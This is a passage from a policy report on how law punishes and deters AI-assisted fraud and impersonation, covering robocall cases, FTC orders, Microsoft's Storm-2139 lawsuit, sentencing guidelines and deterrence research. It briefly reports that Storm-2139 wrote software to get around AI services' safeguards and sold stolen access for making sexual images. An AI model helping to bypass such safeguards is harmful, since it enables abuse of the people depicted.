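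The FCC dealt with Lingo faster. Sixteen days after the calls, it ordered the company to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told every other American telephone company that it could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo had not acted within 48 hours. Losing those connections would have put Lingo out of business, so the order was a more immediate threat than a trial. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC had proposed, and to check its customers more carefully. A prosecutor could probably have done nothing to Lingo, since there is no sign that anyone there knew what Kramer was planning.

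### Acquitted and still liable

New Hampshire's case against Kramer reached a jury 17 months after the calls. Connecticut Public's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that the jury acquitted him on all charges. He did not deny arranging the calls. According to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he argued that the state's voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, as the national party had not approved its date. He also testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

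Three voters and the League of Women Voters had meanwhile sued Kramer. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), written by a magistrate judge, explains that an acquittal does not prevent civil claims under different statutes that require less proof. The magistrate judge recommended awarding each voter $500 under federal robocall law and $2,000 under two state election laws, with the total tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. None of the three had been fooled, and all had voted. The Center Square reported that the district judge accepted the recommendation in November.

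Kramer's cases don't really test whether the lower standard of proof in civil suits made the difference. He never appeared in the civil suit, so the court treated the voters' allegations as true. At his criminal trial, the main dispute seems to have been whether the law covered what he had done, and a lower standard of proof does not help with that. The civil plaintiffs gained more from being able to sue under other statutes.

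### Cloned voices under robocall law

On 8 February 2024, less than three weeks after Kramer's calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices, including cloned ones, count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. Kramer's message was prerecorded, so the Act would have covered it anyway. The ruling matters more for systems that generate speech during the call, whose operators might have argued that nothing was recorded.

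Anyone who receives an illegal call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. State attorneys general can sue for the same amounts on behalf of their residents. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chairwoman, presented this as a main benefit of the ruling. Forty-nine of the attorneys general had agreed to work with the FCC on robocalls.

The ruling became less secure in 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts hearing robocall suits do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A defendant can now argue in those courts that a cloned voice is not an artificial one, but would probably lose because the Act's wording plainly fits cloned voices.

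### The Federal Trade Commission's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much broader law, section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A business can break the ban on deception without meaning to deceive anyone. But the FTC usually can't get a civil penalty for a first offence under section 5 alone. According to Mondaq, it can get one mainly when the offender has broken an earlier FTC order, or has broken a specific FTC rule and knew, or should obviously have known, that it was doing so. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that knowingly does something the agency has already condemned in a case against someone else.

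Specific rules therefore matter a great deal. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, which took effect in April 2024, prohibits posing as a government body, a business or one of their officials. The FTC notes that such impersonation was already illegal, but the rule lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties.

The penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, an amount the FTC set in January 2025. Agencies normally raise their penalties each year for inflation, but the White House budget office told them to keep the 2025 levels, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2026). The government's online copy of the regulation, eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, lists the same figure.

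Suppose a gang uses a bank manager's cloned voice to call 1,000 of the bank's customers. If each call counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is 1,000 × $53,088, or just over $53 million. A judge would probably impose much less, because the FTC Act requires courts to consider the offender's culpability, record and ability to pay.

If the gang clones the voices of the customers' grandchildren instead, it does not break this rule, which covers only the impersonation of businesses and governments. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, but it does not appear to have adopted the change. For now, the rule covers the fake call asking for bail money, perhaps the best-known use of voice cloning, only if the caller also pretends to be, say, a police officer or a law firm.

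The FTC has used the rule mainly in cases that don't involve voice cloning. Compliance Alliance, which advises banks, says the first cases included Click Profit, a scheme that sold online business opportunities, and Superior Servicing, which offered student debt relief. Both operated through named companies that the FTC could sue.

### Rytr and the supply of deceptive tools

The FTC has also tried to use section 5 against a company that supplied an AI tool. Rytr sold a writing assistant with many uses, one of which was generating customer reviews. A user typed a few words, and the program wrote a detailed review that might describe things the user had never mentioned. According to Hogan Lovells, a law firm, the FTC alleged in September 2024 that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and that the feature was likely useful only for producing fake ones. Rytr settled by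 agreeing to stop offering it. The two Republican commissioners voted against the settlement.

One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman when Trump returned to office. The administration then told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review its past orders and seek to undo those that unduly burden AI innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported on 22 December that the FTC had set aside the Rytr order.

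The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepts an old principle that a business breaks section 5 if it gives others the means to mislead the public. It describes three situations in which the principle has applied: the supplier writes deceptive advertising for a shop to use on its customers, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive.

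The FTC concluded that its own complaint fitted none of these. Rytr had not itself written deceptive marketing material, and its tool had honest uses, such as writing a first draft for a real customer to edit. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using the reviews to deceive, or even that anyone had published one. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that, under the original theory, the makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards would be equally liable.

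The point about publication is strong, because a complaint about fake reviews should identify at least one. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil maker doesn't know what its customers write, whereas Rytr kept records of how many reviews each subscriber generated. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one person to need tens of thousands of them. If the FTC had found some of those reviews on a shopping site, it might have been able to show that Rytr had reason to know that subscribers were posting fake reviews.

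"Reason to know" is much easier to prove than an accomplice's intent. A voice-cloning company that leaves six warnings about the same fraudster unread may well have reason to know what he is doing, and the FTC could then get an order against it. Section 5 would therefore reach some careless companies that accomplice law does not, although a company would usually face a civil penalty only if it then broke the order.

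No court ruled on the order or its removal, because Rytr agreed to both. The order lasted almost exactly a year. Unlike a statute, which stays in force until a legislature repeals it, this use of section 5 depended on which party had a majority on the commission. A future commission could revive it.

### State consumer-protection law

States can still act when a federal agency loses interest. Every state has a general law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws let the attorney general seek civil penalties. Texas, for example, allows up to $10,000 per violation, and more if the victims are 65 or older. California is using its own law against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

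These laws apply to any technology, and in many states the attorney general does not have to prove that the business intended to deceive. They are most useful against developers that have made promises to the public. If a company advertises that nobody can clone a voice without its owner's consent, but lets anyone do it, the company has misled its customers whether or not a criminal has used the service. It is harder to sue a company for deception if it has promised nothing, so the laws may encourage developers to say less about their safeguards.

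Many states also let consumers sue, so a pensioner who has lost $5,000 does not have to persuade a prosecutor that her case is worth pursuing. But she still has to find someone to sue, and she may have no claim against the software's developer if she was never its customer.

### Microsoft and Storm-2139

A company can sue hackers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if it has suffered enough harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people under the act without knowing their names. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group, which the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote software to get around the safeguards on AI services. Others sold access, using account keys that the group had stolen from Microsoft's customers. The buyers made sexual images, many of celebrities.

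The customers had left those keys exposed on public websites, but that does not make using them lawful. Besides the hacking claim, the proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) contains claims under copyright, trademark and racketeering law, and under Virginia law on interference with property and contracts.

Microsoft first had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear a case about people who mostly lived elsewhere. It argued that the group had sent the images through a computer in the state and had chosen web addresses ending in ".org" and ".net", which are managed by organisations in Reston, Virginia. This reasoning could bring almost anyone who runs a website before a Virginia court, so it is very useful against offenders abroad.

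The court issued a temporary order and then a longer one, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme. Nobody had been arrested, and Microsoft still did not know most of the defendants' names. When the court made the case public in January, members of the group began to guess one another's identities online, and several people emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Some posted the lawyers' names and photographs. By late February Microsoft could name four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) also reported.

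A civil suit can interfere with a criminal prosecution. Someone who faces both can refuse to answer questions in the civil suit, and may learn from it what evidence the government has. Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois, but it dropped its claims against that person to avoid complications if there were also a criminal case. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of the group to law enforcement in the United States and elsewhere.

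Microsoft's later list of operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, claims that the seizure cut off Storm-2139's income but mentions no arrests or damages. Some of the company's other suits have led to arrests or prison sentences. In November 2024 Microsoft seized 240 web addresses from a group that sold kits for stealing passwords, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of that group to two to three years in prison. Nigerian police made arrests in December 2025, three months after a similar seizure.

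A seizure works even if the offender does not care about the law, because it takes away what he needs to commit the crime. But the effect may not last. Microsoft has had to keep seizing new addresses from several groups as they rebuild, and one court-supervised case against Chinese hackers ran from 2021 to 2025. Acting quickly can also harm innocent people, since judges often grant these orders before hearing the other side. In 2014 Microsoft took control of web addresses belonging to No-IP, a company whose service some criminals were using, and accidentally cut off many of its lawful customers.

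### Why many fines go unpaid

In November 2025, Kramer told AP about the voters' suit: "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts." He had also refused to pay the FCC.

A Supreme Court decision has since shown that Kramer risked little by ignoring the FCC. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's fines are constitutional because they are not binding. The FCC cannot take the money itself. If the offender does not pay, the Justice Department has five years to sue him, and it must prove the whole case again to a jury. Until it wins, he owes no interest and faces no penalty for not paying. For Kramer, the five years end in September 2029. If sued, he could try the arguments that worked in New Hampshire on a second jury, though the government would only have to meet the civil standard of proof.

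Large companies have usually paid FCC fines. The Supreme Court's decision arose from fines totalling about $196 million against four mobile telephone companies over their customers' location data. The companies paid and then appealed. They have licences, reputations and a long-term relationship with the FCC to protect. Even so, Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026) reports that some experts expect more companies to consider refusing to pay.

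Regulators have collected little of the money that robocallers owe. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had imposed $208.4 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790, or about $3 in every $100,000. The FTC had collected $121 million, or about 8%, of the $1.5 billion that courts had awarded it in such cases since 2004. These figures predate cheap voice cloning, but the obstacles to collection have not changed much.

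An offender can't pay more than he has, so the expected payment is roughly *p* × the smaller of *F* and *W*, where *p* is again the chance of being punished, *F* is the penalty and *W* is the wealth that a court can reach. If the leader of the gang that made 1,000 calls in a bank manager's voice has $20,000 within reach, and there is a 1 in 10 chance of a successful case against him, he can expect to pay $2,000, although the maximum penalty is $53 million. A higher maximum raises the expected payment only if *W* is greater than *F*, as it usually is for a bank or a large developer.

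If the leader lives abroad, *W* may be close to zero however rich he is. Courts in most countries refuse to collect penalties owed to a foreign government. They are more willing to enforce damages owed to a private victim, but British courts may not enforce awards that multiply the victim's actual loss, such as the triple damages available under the racketeering law that Microsoft invoked. *p* is zero until someone identifies the leader.

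Fines do not stop some offenders, even when regulators know who they are and where to find them. Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* mentions a man who has run an unlicensed radio station since at least 2012. The FCC has been fining him since 2013. He did not dispute the facts of his latest violation, only his ability to pay.

The government sometimes goes to court to collect a civil penalty from an individual. The FCC fined Scott Rhodes for thousands of racist and threatening calls with false caller ID, and when he did not pay, the Justice Department sued him. In 2024 it won a judgment for the full $9.9 million and an order forbidding further calls. The federal prosecutor in Montana, quoted by the Justice Department, said that the person responsible for such calls "usually escapes accountability". The judgment established that Rhodes owed the money but did not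 ensure that he would pay it. The order may deter him more, because a court can jail him for disobeying it, and being unable to pay would not excuse another call.

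## Should a crime carry a heavier sentence because AI was used?

Many individual offenders cannot or will not pay a fine, so prison remains the main threat against them. Some politicians and prosecutors want longer prison terms for offenders who use AI. This seems fair when AI has helped someone cheat more people or avoid arrest, but American sentencing rules already account for much of that. Italy has made the use of AI an aggravating factor in some circumstances, which means it can justify a heavier sentence. US federal law has no general sentence increase for using AI, and the best-known bill to create one would not raise the maximum prison sentence for any crime.

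### How a federal fraud sentence is set

Congress sets the maximum sentence, but a federal judge starts from the Sentencing Guidelines, written by the US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch. The Guidelines assign each crime an offence level from 1 to 43 and each offender one of six categories based on criminal record. A table converts the two into a range of months. Judges must consider the range but do not have to follow it.

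Wire fraud starts at level 7. The judge then adds levels for the money lost, using a table that the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) adjusted for inflation, effective 1 November. In the adjusted table, a loss of $9,000 or less adds nothing, a loss above $350,000 adds 12 levels and a loss above $750 million adds 30. Having ten or more victims adds 2 levels, or 6 if at least 25 victims suffer substantial financial hardship. Using "sophisticated means", defined as especially complex or intricate conduct in carrying out or hiding the crime, adds another 2.

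The new table lowered the recommended sentence for many frauds in 2026, for reasons unrelated to AI. For a fraud as large as the one against Arup, whether or not it used AI, the loss now adds 20 levels instead of 22. This reduces the recommended sentence for a first offender, before other adjustments, from 87–108 months to 70–87 months.

### Eichner's proposal

Eichner argues that the Guidelines treat deepfake fraud too much like any other fraud. Their increase for identity theft mainly covers people who use one stolen identity to obtain another, so it does not apply to a fraudster who clones an executive's voice to get money. Eichner suggests that the Commission could add 2 levels whenever an offender uses a real person's identity without authority, or could add 4 levels and set a minimum of level 20.

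Suppose a man with no criminal record calls 40 pensioners and cheats each out of $10,000, or $400,000 in all. In one version, he uses his own voice and an invented name to sell them shares in a fake company. In the other, he clones their grandchildren's voices and asks for bail money.

| | Invented name, no AI | Cloned voices, 2-level increase | Cloned voices, 4-level increase |
|---|---|---|---|
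| Starting level | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Loss above $350,000 | +12 | +12 | +12 |
| Ten or more victims | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Use of a real person's identity | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Final level | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Recommended sentence | 37–46 months | 46–57 months | 57–71 months |
| Change | – | 9–11 months more | 20–25 months more |

These figures leave out the increase for sophisticated means, which a prosecutor might well seek in the second version, and the reductions for pleading guilty and for some first offenders. A guilty plea usually takes off 3 levels at this point on the scale. With that reduction, the 4-level increase would add 14 to 18 months.

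Prosecutors can already get much the same result as Eichner's larger increase by charging aggravated identity theft, which adds two years. That would take the recommended sentence from 37–46 months to 61–70. They probably could not combine the two, because under the Guidelines, judges should not add levels for using someone's identity when they are also sentencing the offender for aggravated identity theft. Unless the Commission changed that rule too, Eichner's increase would matter mainly when prosecutors did not bring the identity theft charge or dropped it in a plea bargain.

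The minimum of level 20 would raise sentences most for small frauds. A man who cheats one grandmother out of $5,000 is at level 7, with a recommended sentence of 0 to 6 months. The minimum would raise that to 33 to 41 months.

Neither version of the proposal depends on whether AI was used. The fraudster who used AI to invent an investment adviser would get no increase. But someone who bought $500 of goods with a stolen card number might get the full increase, because the legal definition of identification that Eichner wants the Guidelines to adopt includes card numbers. Almost three years in prison seems far too much for that. The 2-level version is easier to defend, since its minimum offense level would be 12, which means 10 to 16 months in prison.

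### What the Justice Department asked for

In February 2024 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, announced in a speech at Oxford University that federal prosecutors would seek "stiffer sentences" for crimes that AI had made significantly more dangerous. She compared misusing AI to using a gun. Cohen & Gresser's *The DOJ Cracks Down On AI-Powered Crimes* (2024) points out that the law on guns is much harsher. Using a firearm in a violent or drug trafficking crime carries a minimum sentence of five years, which rises to seven if the offender brandishes the gun and ten if he fires it. Monaco's announcement created no such penalty for AI, and prosecutors could only ask judges to apply sentence increases that already existed.

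Cohen & Gresser, a law firm, doubted that those increases would always apply. In its example, a fraudster uses a public AI application to make a recording in which the basketball player LeBron James seems to endorse a worthless crypto token. The recording might fool thousands of investors, but the fraudster only had to type a simple prompt. Typing a prompt is hardly complex or intricate, and it does not require the training that would justify a separate 2-level increase for using a special skill. Eichner thinks prosecutors should argue that making a deepfake counts as sophisticated means, but that argument gets weaker as the tools get easier to use.

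Monaco had promised to seek reforms if the existing sentencing increases proved inadequate. In July 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) asked the Sentencing Commission to consider how AI affects how people commit crimes, and suggested a new increase. According to JD Supra's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement*, the increase would apply to anyone who used AI to commit a federal crime, prepare for it or avoid arrest. It would cover every federal offence, even if the use of AI was not sophisticated.

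The Commission has not adopted that idea. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments Published December 2025* (2025) instead offered two rewrites of the sentence increase for sophisticated means. One would have replaced the existing provisions with a single adjustment, and the other would have given them uniform wording. Sentencing Matters Substack's *The U.S. Sentencing Commission’s Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments* said the definition would become narrower but judges might apply it to more crimes.

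The draft touched on AI indirectly. It would have let judges count the use of "advanced or emerging technologies" in an unusual or non-routine way, as quoted in *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a comment from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market law centre. Ordinary use of an ordinary chatbot might not have met that test.

None of this reached the final package. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* lists the change to sophisticated means among the more ambitious proposals the Commission left out. In August 2026 the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) unanimously adopted its priorities for the next round of amendments, which ends in May 2027. The *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026) does not mention AI, although the Commission plans to review the Guidelines generally and consider changes in response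 to new laws.

### The AI Fraud Deterrence Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced such a bill on 25 November 2025. U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) would set separate maximum penalties for several crimes when the offender commits them "with the assistance of artificial intelligence". The table gives the maximums for an individual.

| Crime | Largest fine now | Largest fine with AI | Longest sentence now | Longest sentence with AI |
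|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail fraud | $250,000 | $1 million | 20 years | 20 years |
| Wire fraud | $250,000 | $1 million | 20 years | 20 years |
| Bank fraud | $1 million | $2 million | 30 years | 30 years |
| Money laundering | $500,000 or twice the sum involved | $1 million or three times the sum involved | 20 years | 20 years |
| Money laundering in a police sting | $250,000 | $250,000 | 20 years | 20 years |
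| Impersonating a federal officer | $250,000 | $1 million | 3 years | 3 years |

The bill would not change any of the maximum prison sentences, though some accounts suggest otherwise. NBC News' *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes of federal officials* (2025), for example, reported a maximum of 30 years for wire fraud committed with AI, but that is already the maximum for wire fraud that affects a financial institution. As drafted, the bill would raise the maximum fine for mail and wire fraud of that kind from $1 million to $2 million, whether or not the offender used AI.

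The bill's drafting could even help a defendant. It sets a maximum of 20 years for mail or wire fraud committed with AI and makes no exception for frauds that affect a bank, which otherwise carry up to 30 years. A defence lawyer could argue that using AI lowered his client's maximum sentence. A court would probably reject this argument, since Congress plainly wouldn't have meant it, but the sponsors should fix the wording.

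The higher fines would also have little effect. A judge can already fine an offender up to twice the gain or loss from the crime, so a limit of $1 million matters only if the gain and the loss are both below $500,000. Few people who steal less than that will have $1 million when the police catch them.

The bill seems unlikely to pass. AGORA's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* lists an earlier version, proposed in November 2024, as defunct. The current version went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and a June 2026 copy of congress.wiki's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* shows no progress after that. Like the GUARD Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless both houses pass it first.

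### Why a higher maximum often changes nothing

If Congress amended the bill to raise the maximum for AI wire fraud from 20 years to 30, the sentence of the man who cloned the grandchildren's voices would not change. Even with Eichner's larger increase, the top of the man's sentencing range would be 71 months, less than a third of the current maximum of 240 months.

The maximum restricts the sentence only when the Guidelines recommend a longer one. For a first offender convicted of wire fraud, the loss alone does not push the top of the range past 20 years until it exceeds $750 million, which gives level 37 and 210 to 262 months. Increases for victims and other factors can push the range past 20 years for smaller frauds, but such offenders usually face several charges, and a judge can make them serve the sentences one after another. The maximum also slightly affects the starting level, which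 is 7 for frauds with a maximum of at least 20 years, including wire fraud, and 6 for most others. A higher maximum might still give prosecutors more leverage in plea bargaining, and it would allow an exceptionally severe judge to impose a longer sentence.

In the 2024 fiscal year, judges gave sentences below the recommended range in 56.2% of economic crime cases and above it in 2.3%, according to Commission figures cited by the NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defence lawyers. When judges used their general discretion to go lower, the average reduction was 57%. If a judge took 57% off the bottom of the range in both versions of our example, the sentence would be about 16 months without AI and 25 months with Eichner's larger increase. The gap would shrink from 20 months to about nine.

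Raising the Guidelines ranges would therefore probably lengthen sentences more than raising the maximum would, but by less than the increase in the ranges. The NACDL also cites research on "anchoring", the tendency of a first number to influence a later decision even if it is a poor guide. A judge who thinks a range of 57 to 71 months is too harsh may still give a longer sentence than if the range had been 37 to 46.

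### Italy and Russia

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October of that year, added the use of AI to the general aggravating factors in the criminal code. It counts only if AI was an insidious means of committing the crime, hindered public or private defence against it, or made its consequences worse. A judge can then increase the sentence by up to a third, so the usual maximum for simple fraud rises from three years to four. The increase does not apply if the judge decides that mitigating factors outweigh the use of AI.

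For a few crimes the Italian law sets a new sentencing range instead. Spreading false information to move the price of unlisted shares normally carries one to five years in prison, but two to seven if the offender uses AI. The law also created a separate offence in which the use of AI is an element of the crime rather than a reason for a longer sentence. Harming someone by sharing a deceptive AI-made image, video or recording of them without their consent now carries one to five years.

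Antipov (2026), in *ИИ станет отягчающим фактором*, reports on a broader draft from Russia's Investigative Committee, which handles the country's most serious criminal cases. It would make the use of information and communication technology, including AI, an aggravating factor for any crime. The committee's chairman, Alexander Bastrykin, has in mind cases where technology was the main means of committing the crime or greatly increased the harm, and does not want an automatically heavier sentence for every offender who used a phone. Russian law already treats the use of virtual private networks and proxy servers as aggravating.

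In late July 2026 Bastrykin's proposal was only a draft, and the committee cannot itself introduce bills in parliament. The proposal would give judges a great deal of discretion. It would also cover "extremism", a charge that Russian prosecutors often bring against critics of the government. Those critics would risk longer sentences for using ordinary technology to publish their views.

### Does AI make the crime worse?

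Supporters of heavier sentences mostly point to the scale of AI crime. Alexander Tolmachev, a Russian member of parliament quoted in Life.ru's *Нейросеть подпишет приговор* (2026), argues that digital tools let criminals target many victims quickly. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer at the University of Waterloo, made a similar point to NBC News about the "scale", "scope" and "speed" of AI fraud. AI also removes some of the effort that once deterred people from crime. AppZen, a company that checks business expenses, found that AI had generated about 14% of the fraudulent documents it received in September 2025, up from none a year earlier.

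Their other main argument is that AI makes offenders harder to catch. A cloned voice hides the caller's own, and fluent text removes the mistakes that might once have alerted a victim. When the chance of punishment falls, the sentence must rise to keep the expected penalty, *p* × *S*, the same. If AI cut our man's chance of punishment from 10% to 5%, his sentence would have to double from 37 months to 74, which is more than even Eichner's larger increase would provide. But offenders may not respond to longer sentences in this way. AI also does not always help them hide, because a company that runs a model may keep records of what they asked it to do.

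The loss table already covers much of the argument from scale. If AI let the man cheat 400 pensioners instead of 40, the loss would be $4 million, which adds 16 levels rather than 12. He would be at level 25, with a range of 57 to 71 months, the same range he would get under Eichner's larger increase for cheating 40. Adding more levels because he used AI would partly punish him twice for the same thing. The Guidelines also add 2 levels for mass marketing, as an alternative to the 2 for ten victims, so they account for attempts to reach many people at once.

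They do miss some kinds of harm. A father who hears what sounds like his daughter screaming may suffer far more than he would from the loss of $5,000 alone. The Commission's proposals of December 2025 would have let judges count psychological harm in fraud cases, but the Commission left them out of the final package as well. The Washington Legal Foundation had objected that the list of harms was too broad and might let prosecutors punish conduct they had not charged. That is a reasonable concern about the wording, but it would still be more precise to base a sentence on the father's distress than on the use of AI, because a human mimic could cause him the same distress.

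The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets lower maximum sentences for threats involving fake images than for threats involving real ones, so Congress has not always treated the use of AI as making a crime worse.

### What counts as using AI?

To increase sentences for using AI, a law must define AI, and the AI Fraud Deterrence Act uses a definition from a 2020 statute. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. This plainly includes voice-cloning software, but it arguably also includes predictive text in an email program and a map app that a fraudster uses to get to the bank. As AI becomes part of nearly all computer use, a literal test would apply to nearly every fraud. The increase would then apply to fraud in general, unless prosecutors chose which offenders deserved it.

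The bill would also create more work for prosecutors at trial. In *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond a reasonable doubt any fact that raises the maximum criminal fine. A prosecutor would therefore have to prove that a voice on the telephone came from a machine rather than a talented mimic, even if nobody recorded the call. The prosecutor might reasonably decide that a larger fine the defendant could never pay is not worth the effort. An increase under the Guidelines is easier to prove, because a judge can usually find the facts on the civil standard of proof.

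Lawmakers could avoid having to define AI by using more general terms, but these can also be too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation warns that the phrase "advanced or emerging technologies" might one day lead to a longer sentence for a fraudster who drove a newly fuel-efficient car. It would prefer the Guidelines to name AI and explain why AI matters, even if the wording soon went out of date. Bastrykin instead prefers a general rule, because detailed ones go out of date quickly.

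It is better to ask what effect the technology had on the crime. The Foundation partly supported another part of the Commission's draft, which would have defined sophisticated means by whether the offender's methods increased the scale of the crime or made it especially hard to detect. That test is technology-neutral. It could cover a novice who fools thousands of investors with a one-line prompt, whom the present test may miss because he did nothing complex. A fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct his spelling would not be covered.

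## Does the threat of punishment deter these offenders?

The threat of punishment probably deters some amateurs from using AI for crime. It has much less effect on professional criminals whose own governments protect them, and almost none on people who expect to die in their attack. Nobody seems to have measured how well punishment deters AI-assisted crime, so the evidence comes mostly from street crime and from computer crime from before AI agents existed. That evidence suggests that the state would deter more offenders by catching a larger share of them than by lengthening sentences, which some politicians propose for crimes committed with AI.

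### Becker's model

The idea of an expected penalty comes from economics. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an article from 1968, treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. Let *Y* be his gain and *S* the punishment, expressed as the sum he would pay to avoid it. His expected utility, or roughly how well off he expects to be, is:

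*p* × *U*(*Y* − *S*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

*U* converts an amount of money into its value to him. The first half of the formula covers the case where a court convicts him, and the second half covers the case where it doesn't. If every dollar is worth the same to him, the formula reduces to *Y* − *p* × *S*, the gain minus the expected penalty.

Suppose a fraudster can gain $50,000 and has a 3 in 1,000 chance of being convicted and sentenced to five years in prison. If he would pay $100,000 to avoid each year, his expected penalty is 0.003 × $500,000, or $1,500. That is less than his gain, so he commits the fraud. The table shows what happens if the state changes the sentence or the chance of conviction. The last column assumes that he cares less about distant years, so each year in prison counts for a fifth less than the one before.

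| | Chance of conviction | Sentence | Expected penalty if all years count equally | Expected penalty if later years count less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3% | 5 years | $1,500 | $1,010 |
| Sentence doubled | 0.3% | 10 years | $3,000 | $1,340 |
| Chance doubled | 0.6% | 5 years | $3,000 | $2,020 |
| Chance raised tenfold | 3% | 5 years | $15,000 | $10,080 |

If all years count equally, doubling the sentence has the same effect as doubling the chance of conviction, and neither comes close to outweighing $50,000. If later years count less, doubling the sentence raises the expected penalty by only a third, while doubling the chance of conviction still doubles it.

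The chance of conviction also has much more room to rise than the length of the sentence. If the fraudster gives every year in prison equal weight, a 10% chance of conviction would cancel out the gain from the fraud. At the current chance of 0.3%, that would take a sentence of 167 years.

Becker noted that many judges already thought the certainty of punishment mattered more than its severity. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk, because they are less troubled by a small chance of a very heavy loss. The model also helps to explain why governments prefer severity. Raising *p*, the probability of conviction, means paying for more police, judges and juries, whereas raising the maximum sentence has no immediate cost. Becker suggested that Britain and America convicted few criminals and punished them harshly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries partly because catching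 people was expensive.

### Certainty and severity

Research on ordinary crime mostly supports the emphasis on certainty. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews this research and concludes that the chance of arrest deters people much more than what happens to them afterward. Older studies compared crime rates in states with different punishments, but they could not show whether punishment was affecting crime or the reverse. Nagin relies on five later studies that he finds more convincing.

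Two of them examined much longer sentences for adults. Under California's "three strikes" law, a person with two convictions for serious crimes faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Helland and Tabarrok compared people with two such convictions to people who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser one. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group facing the longer sentence, though the cost of imprisoning people for so long probably far exceeded the benefit. Raphael and Ludwig studied a programme in Richmond, Virginia, that moved gun cases to federal court, where sentences were much heavier, and found no apparent deterrent effect.

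Two other studies looked at what happens when young people become liable to adult punishment, which is relevant to hacking because many hackers are teenagers. Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at age 18 in Florida. Hjalmarsson found that young men noticed the change and estimated their chance of jail for stealing a car to be 5.2 percentage points higher, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

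In the fifth study, Weisburd and colleagues ran an experiment on people who had not paid court fines. The threat of even a short jail term made many of them pay. Nagin points out that those who didn't pay were very likely to go to jail, so the result fits the emphasis on certainty of punishment. He also infers that the first months of a sentence deter people far more than extra years added to an already long one.

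Durlauf and Nagin do find "overwhelming evidence" of substantial deterrence in a range of settings, but little evidence that harsher punishment adds much. Prison does not seem to deter people from reoffending. It may even make them more likely to reoffend, according to *Five Things About Deterrence*, a summary from the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency.

These findings may not apply well to crimes committed with AI, because most of the evidence on certainty concerns visible police. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. Someone committing fraud by telephone has little reason to worry about a passing patrol. Nagin also doubts that better investigation raises the risk of arrest much, so hiring more detectives might deter fewer fraudsters than Becker's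 model implies.

Offenders also differ in what they stand to lose from an arrest, apart from the sentence. Nagin points out that people fear losing their jobs and the respect of their families, and that this may matter more to them than the punishment itself. A student who lives with his parents has a lot to lose, but a member of a ransomware gang may not if his neighbours do not know or care how he earns his money.

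### Attacks for hire

The best evidence on computer crime concerns denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can count many of these attacks without relying on victims' reports, which they can't do for most frauds.

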